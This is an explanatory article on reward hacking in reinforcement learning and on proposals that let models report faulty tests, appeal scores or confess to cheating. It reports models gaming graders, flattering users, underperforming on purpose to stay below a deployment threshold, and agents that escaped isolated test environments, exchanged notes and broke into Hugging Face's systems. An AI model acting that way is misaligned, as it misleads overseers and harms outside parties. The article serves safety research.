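# Training AI models to critique and contest their own graders

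## How graders shape models, and what it means to contest one

Developers train the models behind chatbots and coding agents in stages. They first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then give it example answers to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, something scores it, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*. The *grader*, which assigns the score, may be a person, another model or an automatic test.

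Graders make mistakes, and a policy tends to learn to exploit them because doing so can score as well as giving a good answer. One remedy is to build better graders. Another is to train the policy, or a second model, to point out the grader's mistakes. Researchers have proposed several forms of this second approach, but it is unclear whether it would make models more honest or just give them something else to exploit.

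### The training loop

In each turn of the training loop, the training program draws a prompt from a stored set. The policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, samples several answers, and the grader gives each one a numerical score. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the score covers the whole answer and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

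The policy learns only from differences between the scores of its sampled answers, so it learns nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same score. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Training also cannot reward a behaviour that the policy never produces.

Developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. For this version of the problem the best possible policy has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point:

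new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Real training only approximates this formula, but it is useful for seeing what a given error in the scores will do.

### Human, AI and automatic graders

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters usually compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, and developers train a *reward model* on those comparisons to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model then grades the policy's answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose recipe became the standard one, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In the usual reward model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log of the odds that raters pick the first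 over the second. Each score is a single number that represents everything the raters cared about, along with whatever swayed them without their noticing, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the method that introduced the term, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Developers can also prompt a model, called an *LLM judge*, to score answers directly, often against a checklist. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, and the reverse is true of AI data. Bias is probably worse for a policy under training, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, while a consistent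 error is always there for the policy to find. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the policy's target is now one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

When a program can check an answer, developers don't need a model of anyone's preferences. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checks are usually unit tests, which run the program on known inputs. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with tests for n = 0, 1 and 10, but a function that had only memorised those three values would also pass. Maths checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the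 final answer, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

### How a grader's error becomes a habit

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres. The policy sometimes gives the correct, hedged answer that it boils at about 90 degrees Celsius, depending a little on the weather. One time in five, it gives the confident, wrong answer that water always boils at 100 degrees. The raters are in a hurry and don't look it up, and they pick the confident answer 60 percent of the time.

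A 60–40 split gives the wrong answer a lead of about 0.4 in the reward model's scores (the natural log of 0.6/0.4). Under the formula above, that lead raises the wrong answer's share from 20 percent to 27 percent with β at 1, 65 percent with β at 5, and 94 percent with β at 10, even though the raters had only a mild preference for confidence. If the policy had started out giving the wrong answer only once in a thousand tries, a β of 10 would have raised its share to only about 5 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting policy's own answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × score).

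This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting an error in the grader instead of doing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The definition doesn't require intent, so the policy in the example need not have a concept of raters or know that the answer is wrong.

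People also use "reward hacking" for something slightly different, a model cheating on a task set in a prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports a case from the software company Cursor, where an auditor model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. It judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. No reward was at stake. Such cheating often does come from training that rewarded it, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a good case for keeping the two apart, because a model can learn to cheat in other ways, for instance from documents about cheating. Correcting the training scores would not remove cheating learned in those other ways.

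A real grader's quirk can be odder than the boiling-point example and harder to trace. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces an increase in the models' mentions of goblins and gremlins to one reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers with the creature words than to answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions. Yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the signal did not apply. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model was already in training.

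Some grading errors do no damage. Shang and colleagues show mathematically that errors on answers the policy almost never gives have almost no effect, and that scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it. An objection to a score can therefore be correct and still not be worth the time.

If the user adds, "It's 100, isn't it? Water always boils at 100," the same wrong answer becomes *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the rate at which a policy endorses the user's belief on prompts where that belief is false, so a wrong answer doesn't count if the user stated no belief. If raters like agreement as well as confidence, as evidence suggests they often do, the gap in scores widens and the problem gets worse.

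Graders don't account for all sycophancy, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive training checkpoints of three open models. After learning to imitate example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These findings are compatible with the amplification result, which concerns when preference training makes sycophancy worse, not where it began. But they limit how much we should expect fixing graders alone to reduce sycophancy, at least if larger commercial models resemble these three, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

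### No way to answer back

If the test writer for the Fibonacci task had typed 54 for the tenth number instead of 55, a correct program would score 0. Adding a comment to explain that the test is wrong would not change the score, because the check runs the code and ignores comments. A program that is correct except that it returns 54 for an input of 10 would score 1. If the policy ever wrote that program, training would make it more likely to write similar ones.

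Ordinary training gives a model no separate way to contest its grade. The model does not see its score, which goes straight to the program that adjusts the parameters, and any protest it writes is just part of the answer. A human rater or an LLM judge might respond to a protest, but the reward then depends on how the protest impresses the grader it complains about, and nobody separately checks whether it is true. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes adding a reporting tool with its own reward, so that an accepted report that a test is flawed would score higher than passing the test.

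### Four kinds of contesting

"Contesting the grader" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for another.

A policy can object that the task or the test is broken. For example, it can report that the test expects 54 when the correct value is 55, either alongside its program or instead of one. Because the claim is about the test rather than anyone's answer, people can often verify it by reading the test and, if it is correct, fix the test for every later run.

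Objecting to a score is closer to an appeal. The policy answers "about 90 degrees", receives a low score, and argues that it deserved a higher one. The developers must show the policy its score and provide an *adjudicator*, a person or model that rules on whether the objection is right. The policy also has a stake in the ruling, and it gains nothing by appealing a score that is too high.

A critique comes earlier, before the rater gives a score. A *critic*, which may be a separate model or the policy in a second role, gives the rater information the rater would otherwise have missed, without complaining about the rater. For example, it might point out that water boils at 100 degrees only at about sea-level pressure, and the rater then uses this to choose between the two answers.

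A policy can also admit that it didn't deserve a good score. Here, the policy returns 54, receives a reward of 1, and then states in a separate report that it fitted the program to a faulty test. Such a report is a *confession* when its reward depends only on its honesty. Without that separate reward, the policy has no reason to confess, because telling the truth can only lower its score.

Appeals and admissions correct different errors. An appeal can raise a score that is too low, and because only differences between scores count, raising the right answer's score closes the gap with the wrong one. But once the policy almost never gives the right answer, there is hardly anything left to appeal. The scores that need correcting are then the ones that are too high, and lowering them takes an admission, a critique or a better grader.

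All four acts take place in training and concern a score or the test that produces it. Disagreeing with a user is different, because when a finished model tells someone that water does not boil at 100 degrees on a mountain, neither the score nor the model changes. A policy could learn to raise excellent objections to faulty tests and still flatter users. The two kinds of disagreement can overlap when developers use users as graders, since contradicting the user can then also mean displeasing the grader. A GPT-4o update of April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, according to company statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it three days after release.

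There are four main proposals for dealing with flawed graders. The first is to reward policies for reporting faulty tests and appealing their scores. The second is to reward honest admissions separately, the third is to train a critic to argue before the grader decides, and the fourth is to repair the grader without involving the policy. Their proponents disagree about what reward could separate sound objections from false ones, whether rewarding objections produces more false ones, whether letting models object reduces cheating or teaches them to cheat, and whether any of these approaches makes a model less inclined to flatter its users.

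## The case for rewarding models that report faulty tests and appeal their scores

Developers want an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest. In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a February 2026 post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Roger Dearnaley argued that such an assistant would tell whoever had set a test if it noticed a way to cheat on it. He argued that ordinary training gives a model no way to report the problem and rewards it for cheating instead. He proposed rewarding honesty more than cheating.

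Models that learn to cheat on tests during training sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A common explanation is that rewarding cheating pushes a model towards the sort of character who cheats. Dearnaley hopes that rewarding reports of faulty tests would push it towards a more honest character. He offers this as an alternative to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model that it may cheat so that cheating changes its character less.

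### Reporting a faulty test

The policy could use the reporting tool with or without attempting the task, and if the adjudicators accepted its report, it might earn 110 percent of the score for a pass. Most of the design deals with checking reports, because without checks the policy might learn to call every test flawed.

The policy has to explain how the exploit works, then prove it with two short, almost identical answers that are both obviously bad, one of which passes while the other fails. In the earlier Fibonacci task, with tests for inputs of 0, 1 and 10, the policy reports that a program can pass by memorising three values, and it attaches two programs. Both return 0 for an input of 0, 1 for an input of 1 and 7 for every other input except 10. For 10, one returns 55 and passes, and the other returns 54 and fails. Neither program computes Fibonacci numbers, and they differ only in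 the value memorised for 10, so an adjudicator can confirm the report by running both and reading one line.

Unless the bonus for reporting a faulty test is large, writing the report has to be much easier than doing the task. Otherwise the model gets more reward by doing the task or exploiting the test.

This kind of proof shows that a test passes bad work. To prove that a test fails good work, such as a test that mistakenly expects 54 instead of 55, the policy must show that its own answer is correct. That is easy for a Fibonacci number but may be very hard for a research problem.

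Several LLM judges with different prompts would examine the proof, with plenty of time to reason. They could also question a copy of the policy that still has the whole attempt in its context. A person would then confirm their verdict. Dearnaley expects reports to be rare enough to make this affordable, and checking a report to be easier than finding the flaw. If the policy's demonstration fails, the judges can pass the report to a model deliberately trained to be good at reward hacking, and accept the report if that model gets the same exploit to work.

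Developers would also include some environments where they already know whether the test is flawed. (An environment is a task together with its test and the simulated computer on which the policy works.) In some, they are confident that the test is secure, so a report suggests that the policy is making up a flaw. Some of these tasks should be especially hard, since a policy that can't do the task has the most to gain from blaming the test. Other environments contain a planted flaw, and reporting it earns the usual bonus. If the policy instead passes the test, that triggers an investigation into whether it did the work or used the flaw, and using the flaw brings a severe penalty.

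A policy that habitually makes false reports would lose reward, but one that makes an occasional mistake would not. After the judges reject a report, the training program would set the same task again without the reporting option, and the judges would compare the new attempt with the report. If the policy uses the exploit it described, it would receive a heavy penalty. If the exploit works, the developers would also learn that the judges were wrong to reject the report. An honest policy could still attempt the task properly, although it would fail if the task can't be done.

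Once the judges accept a report, a security expert checks it quickly. Developers then fix or withdraw the environment and look for the same fault elsewhere. They may find that many earlier passes were hacks. One reader asked how developers could punish a hack discovered so late, since training normally adjusts a policy using its recent answers and the policy would have changed by then. The reply was to go back to a saved copy of the model from before the hack, correct the score and resume training. Reward hacking tends to spread quickly once it starts, so this would probably work better than a long series of late corrections. Dearnaley suggests the same rollback if the expert finds that the policy tricked the judges into accepting a false report, since the developers would then have a very dishonest model.

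He also concedes that the scheme trains a policy to look for ways to cheat, even though it then reports them. That could make it a better hacker, and a less honest user could exploit that skill. He would still prefer tests that nobody can hack, but he sees the reports as a low-effort way to find out which tests can be hacked.

### A right of appeal

A longer proposal from August 2026 would give the policy a right to appeal its scores. Its premise is that better graders have limits, because developers can't foresee every shortcut, and each one they block leaves others for a stronger policy to find. Impossible tasks make this worse, because the policy can then score only by cheating. If developers punish only the cheating they notice, they teach the policy to cheat less noticeably. An appeal gives the policy an alternative to cheating and helps developers identify broken tasks.

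Suppose the task is to add up the figures in a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet is missing. The policy can pause work at any point and appeal. It has to attach evidence that an adjudicator can check, in this case a listing of its files. If the problem is an ambiguous instruction, the policy has to ask the narrowest question whose answer would let it continue. A general complaint that the task makes no sense wouldn't count.

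The policy also states the probability that its appeal will succeed. Its reward for the appeal depends on how accurate that probability is, under a rule such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the appeal succeeds, 0 if it fails). The policy is rewarded for forecasting the ruling well, rather than for winning as in Dearnaley's scheme, so it loses reward when it expresses confidence in a poorly supported appeal.

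A fast adjudicator hears the appeal first, decides the clear cases, and passes the rest to slower, more capable adjudicators, with a person at the top. Because a persuasive appeal might sway an adjudicator, under the proposal one would judge the task before reading the appeal and again afterwards, and a second would compare the two judgments. If the task proves impossible, the training program resets the attempt. Otherwise, the ruling determines whether the original score changes.

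A policy could avoid every penalty for bad appeals by never appealing. To prevent this, the training program would force an appeal at random moments by writing the opening of one into the policy's output. If the policy then forecasts a high chance of success, it loses reward for not having appealed unprompted. This penalty creates an incentive to understate the chance, so the penalty for a bad forecast has to be larger. Developers would also include some tasks they know are impossible. A policy might learn to recognise those tasks and appeal only there, so the random checks would have to continue.

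The same procedure covers appeals against the grader. A maths checker may fail to treat x(x + 1) and x² + x as equal, or a test may require an output format that the instructions never mention. Such mistakes are common because one policy trains on many tasks, and developers usually put far less effort into each grader than into the policy. Engineers often find them by investigating why scores have stalled on a group of tasks. The appeal would go to a separate adjudicator, because the grader that made the mistake would probably repeat it.

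The strongest argument for these appeals is that the developers and the policy both benefit from solvable tasks and accurate graders. This shared interest covers only scores that are too low, because the policy has no reason to appeal one that is too high. For scores that are too high, the proposal adds a confession that is rewarded separately.

Some appeals have no clear answer. If two readings of the instructions are equally reasonable, a pass or a fail would train the policy to favor one arbitrarily. The proposal therefore allows a third outcome, *unresolved*, so the training program can skip the update and flag the task for review.

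Appeals could also make it safer to use stricter graders. A grader that keeps writing new tests to catch cheating may start failing good answers because of strained readings of the instructions. The policy could challenge those tests, and the developers would learn that the grader was rejecting good work.

### The impossible tasks at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, meaning they acted through software tools over many steps. Some escaped their isolated environments, exchanged information on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

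The right-of-appeal proposal uses this incident as its main example. According to the proposal, OpenAI had given the agents an impossible task and a grader too crude to detect this, with no way to object and hardly any monitoring. This interpretation relied on OpenAI's conference talk in early August. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the executives' explanation that the agents had searched outside websites for information they needed to complete their impossible tasks.

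OpenAI's later accounts support much of this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as a key cause and adds that the agents rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join in, which strengthens the case for letting agents stop early.

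METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible.

But the proposal doesn't distinguish between two kinds of impossible task. It describes agents that could tell almost immediately that their task was impossible, because the files they needed were missing. OpenAI writes in its technical report that training runs in May included tasks like that. One was unintentionally impossible because it depended on linked documents that the agent couldn't open. An appeal with evidence would have resolved the problem in minutes.

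The July tasks were harder to judge. They asked agents to break into a program through a particular flaw, and as METR explains, it can be hard to tell whether a flaw allows that. To win an appeal, an agent would have had to show that no attack could work. Some of these appeals might have ended as unresolved, but they wouldn't have included the quick, checkable proof the proposal relies on.

The July runs were also evaluations rather than training, so rewards for appeals could have helped only through habits the models had already learned. That is plausible, because OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for shortcuts, and that the agents did this more often as training went on. The company thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

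Impossible tasks are also only part of the explanation, because most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by a shortcut. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, though OpenAI's version didn't. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. If the agents had been able to ask about the grader and get a truthful reply, they might have stopped, but they would also have learned that their cheating would pass.

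Other precautions might have been enough. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. In later tests, the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents also recognised the attack as unethical and left the message board without being rewarded for it.

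OpenAI's remedies nevertheless include something close to the proposal's first step. The company is making wider use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But someone still has to establish which tasks are broken, and the July tasks show how hard that can be.

### Rewards for disclosed exploits

*RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment*, a post published within weeks of the OpenAI incident, proposes rewarding the policy more for disclosing an exploit than for using it. The policy is told from the start to do the task and to find faults in the test. After finishing its answer, it sees the score and, if the score looks too high, can file a bug report instead of submitting the answer. A valid report earns the higher reward, and a bad one earns a penalty. After a valid report, developers fix the test and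 give the policy the task again, with a note crediting it with the discovery. As the easy faults run out, doing the task should become the better way to earn reward.

Readers who replied thought the idea was promising but hard to police. Training runs many attempts in parallel, so even rare reports could keep human reviewers busy and repeatedly halt training. If a model checks the reports instead, training teaches the policy to fool that model. One reader suggested giving the report's instructions to a weaker model to see whether its scores rise sharply. A sharp rise would show that the trick works, but good advice on the task would raise scores too. The reader therefore also suggested asking the weaker model whether the instructions describe an exploit, but this again relies on a model's judgment.

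The developers also have to decide what to do with the original answer. If training penalises an exploit after the policy reports it, the policy may learn not to report. The same reader proposed rewarding only the report, as with confessions, and either leaving the answer's reward unchanged or dropping the answer from training. Leaving the reward unchanged may teach the policy to cheat a little, and dropping the answer may leave a policy that has noticed an exploit with no reason to do the task well.

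The post also relies on telling the model that good bug reports earn a higher reward. A sceptical reader pointed out that a reward is just a number used by the training program, and that a model doesn't automatically want it. This is fair, but the instruction might still help, because it should produce at least a few reports for training to reinforce.

This approach works best when the grader is a program. *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* acknowledges that faults in a reward model are harder to argue about and probably harder to fix. An earlier proposal, which would also reward a policy for disclosing valid exploits, has the same weakness with chatbots, as its proposer admitted. People can't easily verify that a flattering answer exploits them, and even if they could, developers can't necessarily stop raters from liking flattery. A policy may also flatter by habit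 without working out that this raises its score, in which case it doesn't know of an exploit to disclose.

### Asking an earlier model for consent

In consent-based training, a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning must approve each update. The copy reads an attempt by the model being trained and decides whether training may reinforce it. For example, a delivery robot might discover that it can save time by driving over pedestrians. It gets a high score, but the saved copy refuses consent, so training doesn't reinforce the behavior. The argument for this method assumes that the model starts with reasonably good values, which reinforcement learning might damage. The saved copy's standards can't drift during training because the copy never changes.

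One reader replied that this is ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra LLM judge, whose score is either zero or minus infinity. In the formula for the best possible policy, a score of minus infinity cuts an answer's probability to zero, but an answer that fools the judge keeps its full reward. Training would therefore favour whatever looks good to the earlier model. Another reader added that a robot can do little to influence a judge by driving, while a language model produces text, which is much better suited to persuasion.

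The saved copy also knows less than the policy. If the policy has learned that a box in the road contains a person, the earlier model may see only a box and consent. The proposal suggests asking several copies from different stages of training and investigating when they disagree. It also suggests training the judge to predict what happens in the environment, so that it learns the same facts as the policy. These steps would add to the cost, and copies of the same model may well share some blind spots. One reader was uneasy because a model with bad goals would be eager for a say over its own training.

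### Who checks the last adjudicator

The right-of-appeal proposal explicitly treats the highest adjudicator as correct. Developers can give that adjudicator more time and a record of past exploits, and let it rewind an attempt and rerun it with changes. They can also audit a random sample of attempts that nobody has questioned. But none of this provides ground truth, the correct verdict known independently of the grader. A policy that forecasts rulings accurately has learned what the adjudicators will accept, including when they are wrong. Training it to make those forecasts changes the same parameters that produce its answers, so it may get better at exploiting the adjudicators' weaknesses.

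Appeals would also not stop a model that understood the whole process and was only pretending to cooperate, or one that broke into the training system and forged the rulings. The proposal aims only to make cheating harder than doing the task, and it describes the whole design as speculative. Dearnaley likewise calls his reporting scheme untested, and he thinks outside researchers would struggle to test it without help from a leading AI company.

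## The case for rewarding honest admissions separately

A model that has fooled its grader has no reason to appeal, because its score is already too high. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) think the model will still admit what it did if the admission is rewarded separately. After the model answers, they ask it for a second output, the confession, and reward it only for honesty. They compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving.

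Without such a reward, whether a model admits its failures depends partly on luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that had already learned to report failures on an arithmetic puzzle in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. When the runs differed only in how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding, the share still ranged from 19 to 85 percent. The average hardly fell, so training had not taught the models to hide failures, but the share drifted because the reward did not depend on it. The use of a polite phrase drifted in the same way until the researchers trained the model to use it on a specific cue. This is indirect evidence that an explicit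 reward might steady admissions too.

### What a confession contains

Developers request a confession through a system message, which is an instruction from them rather than from the user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the confession as a report in three parts. The model first lists every objective its answer should have met, including implied ones, then judges whether the answer met each one, and finally lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

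In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count words reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number is right. In its confession, it reports that it described the sport as requested but did not meet the word counts, and it mentions the labels.

An LLM judge scores the confession on how completely it lists the objectives, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. The judge reads the request, the answer and the confession, but not the model's written reasoning. The team left the reasoning out partly because it didn't help much, and partly because confessions should still work if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

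The judge's score affects only the reward for the confession, not the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI applied confession training 25 percent of the time, on different examples from those used for task training. Training therefore never rewards the policy for cheating and covering it up in the same example.

The two rewards still adjust the same parameters, so training on confessions could change the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small add-on set of parameters that stays switched off while the model writes its answer.

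### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A policy that can fool the grader of its answers can presumably fool the judge of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues accept that the judge is fallible, but they argue that honesty is the "path of least resistance" to the confession reward, even when cheating is the easiest way to earn the task reward.

They imagine a coding problem that the policy has a 10 percent chance of solving and a 50 percent chance of passing by fooling the grader. Cheating is five times as likely to pass, so training favours it. The policy is then asked to report whether it cheated. Suppose the judge of that report is no better than the grader, so a false denial also succeeds half the time. Confessing honestly is easier than solving the problem, because the policy only has to state what it did and show the evidence, such as the line of code that tricks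 the test. If the judge confirms honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

The case for rewarding honest admissions separately rests on the assumption that an admission is easier to check than an answer. A judge grading a program has to look for everything that could be wrong with it, while a judge checking an admission only has to look at the fault the policy pointed out. A policy that cheated on purpose should be able to point out the cheating, and more blatant cheating should be easier to prove.

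If the assumption holds, developers can train confessions without knowing which answers broke the rules. This matters because if they did know, they could penalise those answers directly. They can also add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special traps for dishonest models.

But the assumption covers only admissions of particular faults. A policy can also report that it did nothing wrong, or that its worst fault was a formatting slip, and checking this is as hard as checking the whole answer. In one reader's example, a policy has tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the tampering, but a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. The policy then does better by confessing to a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering.

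Barak and colleagues replied that they were working on a heavy penalty for such omissions and on giving the judge more computing time than the policy. The penalty applies only when the judge notices the omission, so with the reader's numbers it would have to be more than 50 times the reward that the policy risks losing through a misunderstanding. Giving the judge more computing time seems more promising, at least for tampering that a careful judge could find.

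### How often the trained model confessed

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its misbehaviour. They tested it on 12 evaluations that differed from its training tasks and covered behaviour such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and cheating. The task in one evaluation was to write a program that took essentially no time to run, which is impossible. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account of the paper, reports that in 11 of the 12 evaluations the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour.

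In OpenAI's headline result, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in only 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all answers, including the many that broke no instruction. When the model did misbehave, it confessed about 74 percent of the time on average across the evaluations.

False confessions were also common in some tests. Across five evaluations of invented facts, the model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 percent of answers, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9 percent, so it failed to admit only about 7 percent of its inventions. But in another 11 percent of answers it confessed to an invention it had not made, and in 42.2 percent it correctly confessed to nothing. About one in five answers without inventions therefore came with a false admission. (The published figures do not account for about 5 percent of answers.) Developers who threw out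 every answer the model confessed to would lose many good ones.

### One weak judge for both outputs

The best test of the least-resistance argument used the word-count task. The OpenAI team chose a weak judge that was bad at counting, and used it to score both the answers and the confessions. The policy learned to fool the judge with tricks such as the "(12)" labels. At the start of training, the judge caught about half of the answers with wrong word counts, and it caught fewer as training went on. Meanwhile, the share of answers with wrong word counts that the policy confessed to rose to nearly 100 percent.

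This is good evidence that a policy can learn to cheat a judge in one output and be honest with the same judge in another. However, the fault in this task is simple to state, and the team did not repeat the training without the confession reward. One of the researchers expected that, without that reward, confessions would have stayed about as accurate as at the start. A sceptic outside the company thought they might have improved anyway, because in some unpublished experiments models that learned to cheat had not become worse at recognising cheating.

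An independent researcher later reproduced part of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. A model half that size judged the answers. Qwen3-8B had to write five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it never got all five lengths right in more than about 10 percent of its answers. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while the judge passed slightly more wrong answers.

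The reproduction supports less of the argument than it might seem to. A word-counting program, rather than the weak judge, scored the confessions, so the policy learned honesty from ground truth. The researcher also couldn't get the policy to discover the labelling trick by itself, and instead wrote a prompt that asked for a word count after each sentence.

The same researcher tested whether pressure would make the model lie in its confessions. The confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, and when it warned that failures would count against the model's score. But when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, the model confessed to only about 3 percent of its failures.

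### More honest or more thorough

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before OpenAI trained it to. When the team examined the failed confessions, they found no deliberate omissions either before or after training. There may have been hardly any lying for the training to remove, and it may mainly have made the confessions more thorough. That would still be useful, but we still wouldn't know whether the method works on a model that lies about what it did. The team also noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and that false confessions rose slightly on some evaluations.

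Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. In most evaluations, the trained model was more likely to say outright that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction. It was less likely to confess fully in one evaluation, where the model learned that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose to stay below that threshold. After training, it often admitted that its answers were wrong without explaining why it had given them. In reply to a reader who found this worrying, Barak and colleagues agreed that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why, and that the method needs more study before deployment.

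*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used five settings to test models that lie. In three of them, the researchers had trained the models to lie or hide what they knew. General honesty training on unrelated examples raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent. Training a separate honest personality worked less well. Even an output trained only to be honest repeated the lies from the model's ordinary answers.

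These results suggest that making the whole model more honest might work better than giving it a separate place to be honest. The OpenAI team thinks its own results count against that conclusion, but neither group has settled the question. A fair test would apply confession training to a model that already lies in its confessions.

Some evidence suggests that such training could work. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. This detected the objectives with a score of 0.98, compared with 0 for models without the training, on a scale where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms. But the benefit almost disappeared when the models learned to give honest reports without also learning to give false answers first, because their reports in that situation had already been honest and the training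 had nothing to correct.

### Honest mistakes and questions nobody asks

A policy can't confess to a fault it hasn't detected. In OpenAI's tests, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected. If hurried raters have taught a policy that water always boils at 100°C, it may give that answer and sincerely report that it was accurate. Confessions therefore look better suited to catching deliberate tricks than errors the policy shares with its grader.

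Models can catch some of the mistakes they missed just by checking their work again. In the Qwen experiments, when the researcher told models without confession training to number every word before confessing, most of the false reports disappeared. Larger models were more likely to do this check without being told.

Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might confess honestly when asked about a problem but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Reading the model's written reasoning can reveal those problems, which they see as an advantage of that approach. In their early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases.

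Leading questions can also produce false admissions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model with no planted flaw. It still "confessed" to specific, harmful-sounding goals, and the wording of the question largely determined the details.

### Why admissions are easier to reward than appeals

An honest model and a self-serving one would both appeal a score that was too low, so it is hard to tell them apart by those appeals. The self-serving model would also appeal a low score it deserved. Developers can't remove that temptation by rewarding honesty separately from the task, because the purpose of an appeal is to change the task score.

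A policy that maximizes only its task reward would not report that its score is too high. Developers can remove the incentive to hide the error by promising not to change the task reward in response to an admission, and then reward the admission separately for accuracy. An admission is also usually easier to prove than a claim that a whole program is correct, because the policy only has to point to the line of code where it cheated.

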